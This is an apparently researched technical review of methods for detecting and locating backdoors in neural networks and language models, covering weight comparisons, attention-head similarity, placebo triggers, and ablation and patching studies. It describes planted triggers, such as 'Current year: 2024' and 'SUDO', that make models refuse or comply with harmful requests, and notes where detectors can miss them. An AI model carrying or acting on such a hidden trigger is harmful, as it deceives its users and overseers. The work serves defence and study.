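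Sorting the weights within each matrix by size solves the problem but loses their positions. It raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for models trained from scratch to recognize handwritten digits, and from 0.44 to 0.90 for those trained to recognize traffic signs. But it lowered the AUC from 1.0 to 0.80 for ResNet image-recognition models that came from the same pretrained network. Models that start from the same network are therefore easier to compare, because any difference in a particular weight must have arisen after they separated.

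The second team also tried subtracting the weights of a reference model before looking for differences:

| Round and task | AUC with subtraction | AUC without |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10, object detection | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| 11, image recognition | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| 13, object detection | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| 14, reinforcement learning | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15, question answering | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| 16, reinforcement learning | 0.89 | 0.89 |

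Subtraction helped in three rounds, particularly on question answering. In round 13, the method's results were close to guessing even with subtraction, while another approach reached 0.93. The method also still needed labelled examples in addition to the reference model, and each round supplied between 120 and 288 models for training.

A third method can work with a single model, and it treats a component that is unlike the others as the sign of a backdoor. In a classifier, the final layer has one row of weights for each possible answer. If a trigger has to produce the attacker's answer whatever else the input contains, the row for that answer tends to accumulate unusually large positive weights. The method adds up each row and tests whether one total is an outlier. In its simplest form it needs no poisoned examples, but the natural variation between rows depends on the architecture and the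 data, so choosing a good threshold still requires other models.

All these methods have difficulty with large models. With the data set and trigger type held constant, detection accuracy fell as the models grew. Reese and colleagues suggest that a backdoor can be spread over many tiny weight changes in a large network, but requires larger changes to individual weights in a small one. They advise caution about this trend because a larger model also gives the classifier more features to learn from, so the classifier needs more training examples, and because backdoors are easier to detect in some architectures than in others.

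None of the results above comes from a large language model. Making a hundred or more labelled copies of such a model would be expensive. The final report also concludes that the signs of a backdoor become statistically insignificant in large, complex networks. As models grew during the programme, methods that try to reconstruct the trigger did better than weight analysis. They also give the defender a trigger to check instead of only the probability that a weight classifier provides.

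### Subtracting the base model

A defender who has the base model of a fine-tuned language model can subtract one set of weights from the other:

ΔW = W_fine-tuned − W_base

Subtracting each head's original weights from its fine-tuned weights removes the similarity the heads had before fine-tuning, which can hide differences in how fine-tuning changed them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two heads start with the same weight vector, of length 10, and fine-tuning adds a change of length 0.5 to each. If the two changes are at right angles to each other and to the original vector, the cosine similarity of the final weights is 100/100.25 ≈ 0.998, but that of the changes is 0. If the two changes were identical, both similarities would be 1, so the first would barely rise while the second would rise by 1.

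Zhong and Raghunathan subtract the base weights for a related purpose. They break ΔW down into a sum of simpler changes, ordered by strength:

ΔW = Σ_i σ_i u_i v_iᵀ

Here σ_i is the strength of a change, v_i is the pattern it responds to and u_i is the direction it adds to the output. The researchers keep the 20 strongest output directions from each of two matrices in every layer, one in attention and one in the feedforward block. The attention matrix combines all the heads of a layer, so these directions do not show which heads changed or whether they changed in similar ways.

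Finding the directions requires no input, but recognizing a backdoor does. The system records how closely the activations of ordinary prompts align with each direction, and flags a prompt whose alignment falls outside the range seen so far. In eight of nine setups with backdoored models, it flagged between 93% and 100% of the triggered examples, with false-positive rates below 1%. In the ninth, it flagged 67%. The researchers think this was because the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", were also common in the ordinary prompts. They got a much better result with other trigger words.

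The method therefore catches a backdoor when a prompt triggers it. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that a defender inspecting a model before release read the prompts that align most strongly with each direction. They point out that this cannot reveal a backdoor if none of the prompts contains the trigger.

Similar weights can reveal many things other than backdoors. The researchers ran a million conversations through OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, three public models with no known backdoor, and had another model describe what the most extreme prompts for each direction had in common. Between 47% and 67% of the descriptions mentioned multilingual text. Others mentioned refusals, mathematics or emoji. All three models had directions for writing prompts for Midjourney, an image generator.

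The Midjourney result matters most for backdoor detection because handling Midjourney prompts, like a backdoor, is a narrow behaviour learned from few examples. In samples of OLMo's fine-tuning data, only 0.10 to 0.13% of the examples concerned Midjourney, yet three directions responded to it. Political content made up 1.7 to 3.7% and had no direction of its own. Ordinary fine-tuning can therefore produce a strong direction for a rare kind of prompt, and a behaviour's share of the fine-tuning data is a poor guide to how visible it will be in the weights.

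The choice of base model matters too. If an attacker poisoned the model before the fine-tuning that the defender examines, the backdoor is in both sets of weights, and subtracting one from the other can remove it. Zhong and Raghunathan also tried their method on the fine-tuned weights alone. This version detected every triggered prompt in some models and did little better than chance in others.

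## Which comparisons would tell a backdoor from ordinary similarity?

An investigator can account for ordinary similarity by measuring how similar a clean model's attention heads are on the same text and subtracting that from the similarity in the suspect model. Jin and colleagues report figures only for poisoned models, so some of the rise in similarity they found could come from the wording of the trigger, the fixed answer, attention sinks or the way cosine similarity is calculated. Each possibility needs its own comparison.

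### Two models and two inputs

The basic design runs two models, one backdoored and one clean, on the same prompts with and without the trigger. The quantity of interest is the difference of differences:

(backdoored, triggered − backdoored, plain) − (clean, triggered − clean, plain)

The first bracket is the rise that Jin and colleagues measured, and the second is the rise that the same change in text produces in a model with no backdoor.

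The clean model has to start from the same weights as the backdoored one and go through the same training steps, but on data in which the trigger does not predict the attacker's answer. The trigger should still appear as often in that data, because a model may process a word that appeared 1,384 times in training differently from one that never appeared.

Keeping the poisoned examples and restoring their correct labels may not be enough. *Attention-Enhancing Backdoor Attacks Against BERT-based Models* (Lyu, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) explains that attackers often take these examples from the classes they want the model to get wrong. If all 1,384 examples were positive reviews and kept their correct labels, the trigger word would become a sign of a positive review. The investigator should therefore insert the word into positive and negative reviews in proportion to how often each occurs.

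The table below uses the published figures for the BadNets attack. The clean-model figures are invented.

| 99th percentile of cosine similarity | Plain | Triggered | Rise | Left for the backdoor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Backdoored model (published) | 0.9149 | 0.9921 | 0.0772 | |
| Clean model, case 1 (invented) | 0.910 | 0.980 | 0.070 | 0.0072 |
| Clean model, case 2 (invented) | 0.910 | 0.915 | 0.005 | 0.0722 |

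About nine tenths of the published rise would occur without a backdoor in case 1, but almost none of it would in case 2. The published figures are compatible with both cases.

### The nearest existing results

Nobody appears to have run this design on head similarity. Lyu and colleagues did run it in their 2023 paper on a related quantity, the average share of attention that a token receives. They used BERT models for sentiment analysis. These are their figures for the 1% of heads with the highest values:

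| Average attention per token | Clean models | Backdoored models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tokens of a plain review | 0.071 | 0.071 |
| Trigger in a triggered review | 0.210 | 0.890 |
| Other tokens of a triggered review | 0.077 | 0.077 |

The difference between the two rises is (0.890 − 0.071) − (0.210 − 0.071) = 0.680. The clean models show about 17% of the rise, so even a model that has learned nothing about the trigger has a few heads that attend to it more than to an average word.

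The figures for plain reviews probably contain no information about the models. Each row of an attention map sums to 1, so in a text of n tokens the average attention per token is 1/n for every head in every model, provided the average includes all the tokens. The useful comparison is therefore between 0.890 and 0.210. The gap is still large, but it concerns the concentration of attention in a few heads. Over all heads, the figures are 0.125 and 0.042.

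*Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* contains the same table, so its result on attention to triggers is not separate evidence. *A Study of the Attention Abnormality in Trojaned BERTs* (2022), from the same research group, reports a similar contrast in the share of models affected. At least one head shifted its attention from a strongly positive or negative word to the trigger in 79% of backdoored IMDB models, compared with 10% of clean ones.

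Bhojanapalli and colleagues compared a model trained on Wikipedia with one trained on random data by measuring head similarity in both models on two kinds of input. The same method would apply directly to a poisoned model and a matching clean model.

### Placebo triggers

The matched clean model shows what the trigger's words do when a model hasn't learned to treat them as a trigger. A placebo trigger provides the same kind of control inside the backdoored model. It resembles the real trigger in length, rarity and position, but the model never learned to respond to it. Lyu's hijacking study used harmless words as this control for attention distance.

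A good placebo is easier to find for some attacks than for others. Jin and colleagues don't say whether they chose one of their three BadNets trigger words per model or per example, so all three may be triggers in the same model. "mb" and "tq" would be safer placebos, since they come from the same family of rare words that earlier attackers used. For HiddenKiller, the placebo should be the same review rewritten to fit a different but equally unusual grammatical template, because any rewriting changes the text.

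A placebo for the trigger "Current year: 2024" should share little of its wording, because parts of a trigger can activate a backdoor. The placebo should also produce the attacker's answer no more often than plain text does.

*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that its measure of sinks on the first token tends to fall as the input gets longer. A trigger made of three phrases could therefore change the similarity between heads just by lengthening the prompt, and a one-word placebo would not reproduce this effect.

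A placebo doesn't determine the model's answer, so it can't test whether any cue that does would make attention heads similar. That test requires a natural trojan, a phrase that controls the answer although nobody planted it. In their hijacking study, Lyu and colleagues looked for natural trojans among 5,486 neutral words and among phrases generated for the purpose. To qualify, a word or phrase had to push a text model to one wrong label on more than 90% of inputs and lower its average confidence in the right label to below 5%. Many clean models had at least one such word or phrase.

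The researchers then checked whether any of these words or phrases hijacked a head. This check alone correctly classified 94 to 97% of the BERT models as clean or backdoored. So unlike planted triggers, natural phrases that control an answer apparently don't often hijack heads. The evidence is indirect, because the percentage includes clean models in which the search found no phrase, and hijacking is not the same as similarity. Measuring the cosine similarity between heads on these phrases would be a direct test.

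### The same answer in every condition

Jin and colleagues measured the attention map's rows for the answer tokens, and a trigger changes the answer. In any model, with or without a backdoor, the tokens of a stock apology may attend to the prompt differently from those of a recipe. An apology is also usually shorter, so its block of the attention map has fewer rows.

The investigator can remove this difference by adding the same answer after the prompt in every condition, instead of letting the model write its own. A language model computes attention for any tokens it receives, including ones it would not have generated.

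However, an answer that the model would not have written may itself disturb the model's heads. The attacker's answer fits only when the backdoored model receives its trigger, and an ordinary answer fits only in the other three conditions. The investigator should run the test with each answer. If the backdoored model shows the larger rise both times, the mismatch is unlikely to explain the difference.

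Sentiment tasks need no forcing if the investigator uses reviews that both models already call negative, the attacker's chosen label.

The last prompt token comes before the answer, so its attention row cannot depend on the answer. This row lies just outside the block that Jin and colleagues define, but any repeat of the experiment should include it because the model predicts a one-word label at that position.

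### Removing the sink

If heads look alike only because they become idle and attend to the first token, deleting that token's column should remove the similarity. The investigator then rescales what is left of each row. If a_t is the share of attention that token t gives to the first token, the new weights are

Ã(t,j) = A(t,j) / (1 − a_t) for every other token j

In *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) use this formula to explain what a sink does. The vector that a head copies from the first token is close to zero, so the head's output is roughly (1 − a_t) times what it would be with the rescaled weights. When they set that vector to zero, the models performed almost as well as before. Deleting the column therefore discards attention that has hardly any effect on the output.

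The table shows two invented pairs of heads. In the first pair, both heads are nearly idle. In the second, they share the trigger.

| Attention of each head | Cosine before | Cosine after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.90 on the first token, 0.10 on a token of its own | 0.988 | 0 |
| 0.50 on the first token, 0.45 on the trigger, 0.05 on a token of its own | 0.995 | 0.988 |

The rows in the block that Jin and colleagues use don't sum to 1, because some attention goes to the answer. The investigator would divide each row by its total attention to the prompt.

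Rescaling can also create similarity. If two heads put 0.99 of their attention on the first token and the remaining 0.01 on the same comma, their cosine after rescaling is 1, although it reflects only a hundredth of their attention. Leaving out rows with a very small remainder avoids this. The average of 1 − a_t, which Fu and colleagues use to measure a head's importance, is also worth reporting for each condition, because a drop under the trigger would be direct evidence that heads become idle.

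The first token may not be the only sink. *Unveiling and Harnessing Hidden Attention Sinks* (2024) reports that full stops, colons and line breaks often draw far more attention than other tokens. The investigator should list the clean model's sinks on plain text before looking at any triggered results, and remove the same ones in all conditions. Removing every colon would delete part of the trigger "Current year: 2024", so it would be best to run that analysis both with and without the trigger's own colon.

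Removing the sink's column makes more sense than discarding every head that has a strong sink, because a head can be idle for one token and active for the next. Sok and colleagues found that removing any one such head had little effect on MMLU accuracy. But *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) identified the heads that models use to work out an altered rule of addition and found that many of them also attend to the start marker, mostly at positions that don't matter for the task.

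### A second measure of similarity

The cosine similarity between two heads' attention patterns can rise even if the heads share no more attention than before, because it also rises when they spread their unshared attention over more tokens. A trigger that adds words to a prompt gives them more tokens to spread it over. The total-variation similarity would stay the same in that case, but both measures should rise if the heads really converge.

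Centered kernel alignment could serve as another check, since it would compare what the heads output instead of where they attend. But unrelated components also score above zero. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that the score expected by chance grows with the number of dimensions and shrinks with the number of inputs. For independent, normally distributed data with d dimensions and n inputs, the linear version gives about d/(n + d). The heads of Llama2-7B have 128 dimensions, so two unrelated heads would score about 0.56 with 100 prompts and 0.01 with 10,000.

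Their remedy is to shuffle the inputs for one of the two components, so that its response to one prompt is paired with the other's response to a different prompt. Repeating this many times gives the range of scores that chance produces, and only the part of the real score above that range counts. When they applied this to the claim that neural networks become more alike as they grow, most of the convergence disappeared under measures of overall structure, but it remained under measures of which inputs a network places close together.

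The structure of the inputs can also make networks look alike. In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) compared the first layers of two image networks whose weights they had scrambled with random noise. The centered kernel alignment between them was 0.99, higher than the 0.95 between a trained network and its fine-tuned copy. Images with similar pixels stay similar after a random layer, so both scrambled networks reproduced the same pattern of similarities among the images.

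Cui and colleagues corrected for this by regression:

dK = K − α·K⁰

The correction subtracts αK⁰ from K, where K is the table of similarities between inputs as the network represents them, K⁰ is the same table for the raw inputs, and α is the multiple that removes as much of K⁰ from K as possible. After the correction, the scrambled pair scored 0.43 and the related pair scored 0.72.

An investigator could adapt the idea to attention by subtracting a reference map from every head's map and comparing the remainders. A reasonable reference would be the matched clean model's average map on the same text, since the backdoored model's average already includes attention to the trigger. The adaptation might not work in every layer. In a test on networks with eight blocks of layers, the corrected measure detected all the related pairs in the first four blocks and almost none in the last four.

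### Choosing the most similar pairs

The 99th percentile describes only the most similar pairs, and selecting the top of a range produces high values by itself. Gröger and colleagues show that the best match between two unrelated networks rises with the number of layers compared. Best matches can be very high with no backdoor involved. *IAM* (2025) paired attention maps of Qwen2-7B with the most similar maps of the larger Qwen2-72B and found an average cosine similarity of 0.954. For models from different families, the average was 0.568, so selection can't account for all of the 0.954, and related models evidently attend in similar ways.

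The investigator should select the top 1% of pairs separately in each condition. Picking the pairs whose similarity rose most in the backdoored model and then looking up those same pairs in the clean one would bias the comparison, because some of them would have risen most by chance, and those chance increases wouldn't recur in the clean model. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) applies the same principle to shuffled data by repeating the selection after every shuffle.

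### Little room near 1

A cosine cannot exceed 1, so it has little room to rise for pairs that are already very similar, and a small rise can mean a large change in angle. The published rise of 0.0772, from 0.9149 to 0.9921, reduces the angle from about 23.8 degrees to about 7.2, a change of 16.6 degrees. A rise of the same size from 0.3000 to 0.3772 would reduce it by only 4.7 degrees.

The choice of scale can reverse the result. If the clean model's cosine had risen from 0.80 to 0.90, it would have risen more than the backdoored model's (0.10 against 0.077), but the angle would have changed less (11.0 degrees against 16.6).

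Models that start at the same level avoid most of this problem, which is another reason to match them closely. In the two invented cases above, the backdoor accounts for 3.6 and 15.9 degrees of the change in angle, so its effect is larger in the same case on both scales. But its share in case 1 is 9% of the rise in cosine and 22% of the change in angle, so it is best to report both.

Neither scale helps much if the heads are nearly identical on plain text. In Llama 3.1 405B, attention sinks alone probably put more than half of all pairs above 0.94 similarity. The investigator would have to remove the sinks first or use the median instead of the 99th percentile.

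### How many models?

Each head in Llama2-7B belongs to 1,023 of the model's 523,776 pairs of heads, so a change in one head can shift 1,023 cosines at once. The pairs are therefore not independent samples, and all the heads come from a single training run. Testing one poisoned model on thousands of prompts can show how that model reacts to its trigger, but not how poisoning affects models in general.

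For the general claim, each model counts as one observation and contributes a single number, such as its average rise from plain to triggered prompts. The hijacking study by Lyu and colleagues meets this standard, with 450 backdoored and 450 clean models for the IMDB reviews alone.

A permutation test suits small numbers of models. If poisoning had no effect on the rise, every way of assigning the labels "backdoored" and "clean" to the models would be equally likely. The investigator calculates the difference between the two groups for every possible assignment. The p-value is the share of assignments that give a difference at least as large as the real one.

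The labels "backdoored" and "clean" can be assigned to three models of each kind in 20 ways. Even if every backdoored model shows a larger rise than every clean one, the one-sided p-value cannot fall below 1/20, or 0.05. Five models of each kind allow 252 assignments, which lowers the limit to about 0.004. Jin and colleagues give figures for three backdoored models and no clean ones, so only one assignment is possible and this test cannot be run.

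These limits assume that the investigator can shuffle the labels freely, for example because every model saw the training data in its own random order. If each clean model is instead the twin of a particular backdoored one, with the same order of examples, the labels can only change places within a pair:

| Models of each kind | Lowest p-value, free shuffling | Lowest p-value, swaps within pairs |
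| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 1/20 | 1/8 |
| 5 | 1/252 | 1/32 |
| 7 | 1/3,432 | 1/128 |

Pairing removes differences due to the order of the data, but it takes more models to reach the same limit.

The models should also all be backdoored with the same attack. BadNets, HiddenKiller and CBA models have different triggers, so comparing them does not repeat the same experiment. Ten copies of Llama2-7B per attack seem feasible, since Jin and colleagues ran all their experiments on a single graphics processor.

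### What each explanation predicts

In the table, the "gap" is the difference of differences between the backdoored and the clean model.

| Reason for the published rise | Clean model on triggered text | Backdoored model on a placebo | Gap with the same answer everywhere | Gap without sinks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heads converge on the trigger | Little or no rise | Little or no rise | Remains | Remains |
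| Unusual text makes heads alike in any model | Similar rise | Similar rise | None to begin with | None to begin with |
| The attacker's answer changes the rows | Little or no rise | Little or no rise | Disappears | Probably remains |
| Heads become idle and attend to the sink | Little or no rise | Little or no rise | Probably remains | Disappears |
| A mixture | Smaller rise | Smaller rise | Shrinks | Shrinks |

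Comparisons with a clean model and a placebo can rule out unusual text as the cause of the rise in similarity. That cause is plausible because repeated words strongly redirect attention in clean models. But these comparisons can't distinguish heads that converge on the trigger from heads that change because of the answer or become idle, since the backdoor causes the rise in all three cases. The difference matters because Jin and colleagues explain the similarity by attention to the trigger and expect the similarity to identify the heads that need repair.

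If several causes contribute to the similarity, their separate effects may not add up to the total. For instance, heads may idle because the answer is easy, so forcing the answer and removing the sinks would partly remove the same effect. The investigator should apply each control alone to measure its effect, then all of them together to see what remains. If a gap still remains, the learned link between trigger and answer makes heads more alike. The investigator would have to switch those heads off to find out whether the attack needs them.

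## What happens when the suspicious heads are switched off or swapped?

A trigger can make heads more alike even if those heads do not carry the backdoor. For example, one early head might detect the trigger and pass a signal to a feedforward block that produces the refusal. Forty later heads might also attend to the trigger without copying anything that affects the answer, or they might become idle because the answer is already determined. The trigger would cause their similarity either way, yet the model would refuse just as reliably without them. To find out which heads the attack needs, an investigator has to change them and check the output.

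### Two interventions on one prompt

Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attribution*, planted the same kind of refusal backdoor as Li and colleagues, with "Current year: 2024" as the trigger. In one of their examples, the model refuses a request for an algorithm for making a scrambled egg only when the trigger comes before it.

To ablate a head on this prompt, an investigator takes three steps:

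1. Run the model on the triggered request and record the probability of the refusal.
2. Run it again, but replace the head's output with zeros, or with its average output on ordinary prompts, and let the later layers continue from there.
3. Compare the two probabilities.

If the refusal becomes much less likely, the attack depends on that head, at least on this prompt and with every other head working. But the head may not be specific to the trigger, since a model needs some heads to produce any coherent answer. To check, the investigator can ablate the same head on the request without the phrase. If the cooking instructions also become incoherent, the model uses the head for ordinary answers too.

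Setting a head's output to zero can disturb the later layers in ways unrelated to the backdoor, because the head may never output zero in normal use. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) describes replacing only the head's attention map with one that spreads attention evenly over the current token and all earlier ones. This suits the question about similarity because it removes only the head's choice of tokens. But an idle head normally attends to the sink and adds almost nothing, and an even spread would make it add to each token a mixture of that token and all earlier ones.

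Activation patching works in the other direction. The investigator saves the head's output from the triggered run, then runs the model on the untriggered prompt and pastes the saved output in. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, express the result as a percentage:

recovery = 100 × (D_patched − D_untriggered) / (D_triggered − D_untriggered)

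D measures how strongly the model prefers the attacker's output to the ordinary one. Suppose D is −4 without the trigger, 6 with it and −1 after patching. The head then recovers 30% of the trigger's effect. A high recovery shows that the head's output can change the model's behaviour by itself. The investigator can also paste an untriggered output into the triggered run, which resembles ablation but uses a value the head produces.

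The choice of untriggered prompt also affects the results. Kulumba and colleagues first replaced the trigger's tokens with random noise, and in six of ten test cases the model then wrote garbage such as repeated characters or fragments of code. When they used common English words instead, restoring the hidden state at layer 3 recovered 47% of the effect rather than 1%. A placebo trigger avoids this problem because it is ordinary text of the same length as the trigger.

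### When heads cover for one another

Suppose that each of five heads recognizes the trigger and adds one unit to a refusal signal, and that the model refuses once the signal reaches a certain level. What the two interventions reveal depends on that level:

| Units needed for a refusal | Ablate one head | Ablate all five | Patch in one head | Patch in all five |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Still refuses | Answers | Refuses | Refuses |
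| 3 | Still refuses | Answers | Answers | Refuses |
| 5 | Answers | Answers | Answers | Refuses |

If a refusal requires three units, testing any one head alone reveals nothing, even though the five heads together make up the whole backdoor. Only the tests on the full group give the same result in every row.

Ablating heads one at a time can be especially misleading when the heads were flagged for their similarity, because heads that attend to the same tokens may compensate for one another. If a detector flags twenty similar heads and ablating each one alone changes nothing, the twenty may still produce the behaviour together. The investigator has to ablate all twenty at once and then ablate twenty other heads for comparison, since losing that many heads may harm any behaviour. Recording the probability of the refusal, and not just whether the model refuses, also helps because ablation may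 lower the probability without changing the answer.

### How many heads does an attack need?

Yu and colleagues tested groups of heads in Llama-2-7B-chat and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. They planted three backdoors in each model, using 1,000 training examples, 10% of them poisoned. One changes the label of a sports story when extra sentences surround the prompt, one produces the refusal described above, and one makes the model comply with harmful requests that contain the word "SUDO".

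They scored heads by patching. For each head they calculated ā, its average output at the last token of triggered prompts. They then ran the model on an untriggered prompt x with ā in place of the head's own output, and measured the change in the probability of the attacker's output y′:

effect = P(y′ | x, head output = ā)^(1/n) − P(y′ | x)^(1/n)

Here n is the number of tokens in y′, and the exponent converts the probability of the whole output into a typical probability per token. A head's final score is the average effect over many prompts.

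No single head came close to producing the attack. Most scored near zero. One head in layer 30 of Llama-2 raised the per-token probability of the refusal by about 20%. If that means a rise from 0 to 0.2, a ten-token refusal would still have a probability of only 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million.

The researchers then ablated the highest-scoring heads by setting their outputs to zero. The table gives the attack success rate in percent.

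| Model and backdoor | No heads removed | 1 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2, news label | 100.0 | 98.39 | 95.16 | 29.03 | 9.68 |
| Llama-2, refusal | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.22 | 98.44 | 69.53 |
| Llama-2, harmful compliance | 75.78 | 60.94 | 11.72 | 7.81 | 3.52 |
| Qwen2.5, news label | 91.94 | 90.32 | 85.48 | 59.68 | 30.65 |
| Qwen2.5, refusal | 100.0 | 100.0 | 87.50 | 82.42 | 90.62 |
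| Qwen2.5, harmful compliance | 78.91 | 75.00 | 77.34 | 66.80 | 54.30 |

The work appeared as a poster at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026 under the title *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*. According to both versions of the abstract, removing about 3% of heads is enough to cut attack success by over 90%. Thirty-two heads are about 3% of Llama-2's 1,024. The claim holds for two of the six rows, and in the other four the relative reduction ranges from 9% to 67%.

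Llama-2's news backdoor seems to rely on redundant heads, since removing eight has little effect but removing sixteen has a large one. Its harmful-compliance backdoor starts to weaken with the first head removed and continues to weaken as more are removed. The amount of redundancy evidently depends on the backdoor, even within one base model.

Yu and colleagues did not ablate random heads for comparison, so some of these reductions could come from general damage. In a related test, they added up the average outputs of the top 32 heads to make a "backdoor vector", then subtracted it from the hidden state at a single layer. For harmful compliance in Llama-2, this lowered attack success from 75.78% to 0.39%, while vectors made from random heads lowered it only to 71.41%. The selected heads' outputs therefore carry something specific to the trigger.

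The refusal backdoor in Llama-2 gives an unusual result. Removing the 32 heads leaves attack success at 69.53%, but subtracting their combined output lowers it to 4.69%. One explanation is that heads and feedforward blocks outside the 32 add the same direction to the hidden state. Subtraction would cancel their contributions too, while removing the 32 heads would not. Subtraction could also overshoot, pushing the model further from refusal than it would be without the trigger.

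Even the 69.53% may be too favourable, because Yu and colleagues counted a refusal only if it contained the exact stock sentence. A small replication by one person, *why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor*, repeated the refusal experiments on both models and had another language model grade the answers. After 32 heads were removed from Llama-2, attack success on new prompts was about 65% by the exact-sentence measure. But 58 of the 256 answers had switched to a variation such as "We are sorry", and when all refusals were counted, the attack still succeeded about 99% of the time. On Qwen2.5-7B, ablation brought back some good answers, but answers to ordinary prompts began to get worse once two heads were removed, before the backdoor had weakened much. The replication covers only one kind of backdoor, but the same measurement problem applies to any defence evaluated by counting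 an exact phrase.

*Backdoor Collapse* reports a much larger role for single heads. Ablating one head in the layers most important to the backdoor, by replacing its attention map with evenly spread attention, lowered attack success by 38.2 to 60.2%. This could mean that the paper's backdoors had less redundancy, or that evenly spread attention did more damage than zeros would have.

*SafeSeek* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) used an optimizer to choose which parts of a model to remove. It attached an on-off switch to each unit (a weight, neuron, head or layer) and trained the switches so that the remaining model would answer triggered prompts normally. Removing the chosen units, which made up 0.42% of the model, lowered attack success from 100% to 0.4% and preserved over 99% of general performance. This is strong evidence that removing a small set of units can be enough to disable a backdoor.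 However, the optimizer searched for any set that worked, so other sets might work equally well. The search also did not use similarity between heads.

### Are these also the heads that look alike?

Nobody seems to have checked whether the heads that become similar are the ones the attack depends on. Yu and colleagues do not report how similar the attention maps of their top heads are, and Jin and colleagues do not report which heads became similar or whether the attack still works without them. The two groups used closely related models and had one trigger in common, so this should be easy to check.

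The 32 top heads of Llama-2 form 496 pairs. Jin and colleagues' percentile cutoff selects the most similar 1% of all pairs, or about 5,200. Even if these causal heads were so similar to one another that all 496 of their pairs made the cutoff, more than nine tenths of the selected pairs would still include at least one head outside the 32.

The two studies also measure different positions. Yu and colleagues take each head's output at the last token of the prompt. That token's attention row lies just outside the block that Jin and colleagues compare. An investigator should calculate both measures for that row to check whether the heads whose similarity rises most under the trigger also have the largest effect when patched, compared with other heads in the same layer.

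Swapping only the attention maps would be a more direct test. The investigator runs the prompt with a placebo of the same length in place of the trigger, saves the suspicious heads' attention maps, and makes those heads use the saved maps in the triggered run. The heads can still copy information from the triggered prompt, but the trigger no longer affects where they attend. If the attack fails, it depends on where these heads attend. If it succeeds, their convergence is probably a side effect, or other heads are compensating for the change. Using maps from the triggered run in the placebo run would be hard to interpret, because the heads would attend to the placebo and have no trigger to copy from.

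Comparing a poisoned model with a clean one does not answer the question either. A small study of Qwen2.5-3B by Baker and Babu-Saheer found that poisoning changed attention mainly in the later layers. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* cites this study but objects that such a comparison does not separate the heads that process the trigger from anything else that poisoning changed.

### A trigger that works through ordinary language heads

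The language-trigger study avoids that problem by staying within one model at a time. It uses the Gaperon models, which have 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. Their developers planted two harmless backdoors during pretraining. One three-word Latin phrase makes the models continue English text in French, and another makes them continue it in German.

The researchers took 1,000 English passages, split each into an opening and a continuation, and had a language model translate both parts into French, German, Italian and Spanish. They also wrote ten placebo triggers for each real one, with the same number of tokens in total and in each word. To find the heads that respond to the French trigger, they ran English openings followed by a placebo, replaced one head's output with its average under the real trigger, and calculated

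Δ = log p(y | placebo, patched head) − log p(y | placebo)

where y is the first token of the French continuation. A large Δ means that the head's usual output under the trigger makes French more likely even though the trigger is absent.

They found the ordinary language heads in the same way but without any trigger. This time they patched a head's average output on French openings into runs on English openings. They then compared the top ten heads from each search, using the Jaccard index, the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If the lists share X heads,

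J = X / (20 − X)

The index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43 across the three models and two languages, so the two lists shared three to six of their ten heads. In the 8B model, they shared five heads for French and six for German. The expected index for two random lists is below 0.01.

The location of the heads doesn't explain an overlap of five or six. Heads that matter for the next word tend to be in the upper layers whatever the task, so two lists of them should overlap more than random lists drawn from the whole network. But in the 8B model, the trigger heads are mostly in the upper third, which has about 340 heads, and two random lists drawn only from there would share just 0.3 heads on average.

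The shared heads also produce similar outputs under the trigger and on ordinary text. For each model, the researchers took the most strongly overlapping head and calculated the cosine similarity between its average output under the trigger and its average output on ordinary text in the same language. The similarity was 0.13 for French in the smallest model and between 0.37 and 0.80 in all other cases. Outputs for different languages had similarities closer to 0. Each score compares a head with itself, so these results are not evidence that different heads become alike.

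Head 17 in layer 27 of the 8B model is on both French lists. Ordinary training can explain why the model has a head that promotes French, and the planted examples explain why three Latin words activate it. The same head can therefore be both a product of ordinary training and part of a backdoor. However, the developers planted the triggers during pretraining, so poisoning could have helped shape these heads. The Italian and Spanish results make this less likely, since the model uses many of the same heads for those languages, which have no trigger.

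If the French trigger made these heads more alike, an ordinary request for a French translation might do the same. A similarity test that used only English answers for comparison would then flag normal French as a sign of the backdoor.

When the researchers removed the overlapping heads, the two larger models predicted French continuations about as well as they did after losing random heads. For German, removing the overlapping heads did more harm than removing random ones, both with the trigger and with ordinary German text. The French result could mean that the overlapping heads matter little for French, or that other heads make up for their loss. The researchers suggest that Gaperon's large share of French training data gave it redundant pathways for French. That fits the patching results, where single heads did promote French, but the researchers did not test it by removing larger groups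 of heads.

The measure may also have hidden an effect, because it averaged over a whole continuation that the researchers supplied to the model. After a few French words, the language is clear from the text, and heads that started the switch would no longer matter much. German could be less robust to the loss of these heads because the models were trained on so little of it.

### Many small contributions and one bottleneck

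Kulumba and colleagues, from the same group, traced in more detail how the 8B model processes the French trigger. Heads in layers 3 to 7 gather information from the trigger's nine tokens into the last one. The researchers patched all 128 heads in layers 3 to 6 one at a time, and none recovered more than about 3% of the trigger's effect. The top ten together recovered 20 to 25%. When the researchers scrambled the nine tokens, every head's effect was close to zero, so the small contributions are specific to the trigger.

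These heads probably do not all do the same thing, although this kind of cooperation could make many heads look alike. Four of the five possible rearrangements of the three Latin words hardly weakened the trigger, with success rates above 96%, but scrambling tokens across words destroyed it. The researchers suggest that different heads put together different words and add their results to the same hidden state. If so, the heads that build the trigger signal have different targets, and a search for near-identical maps could miss them.

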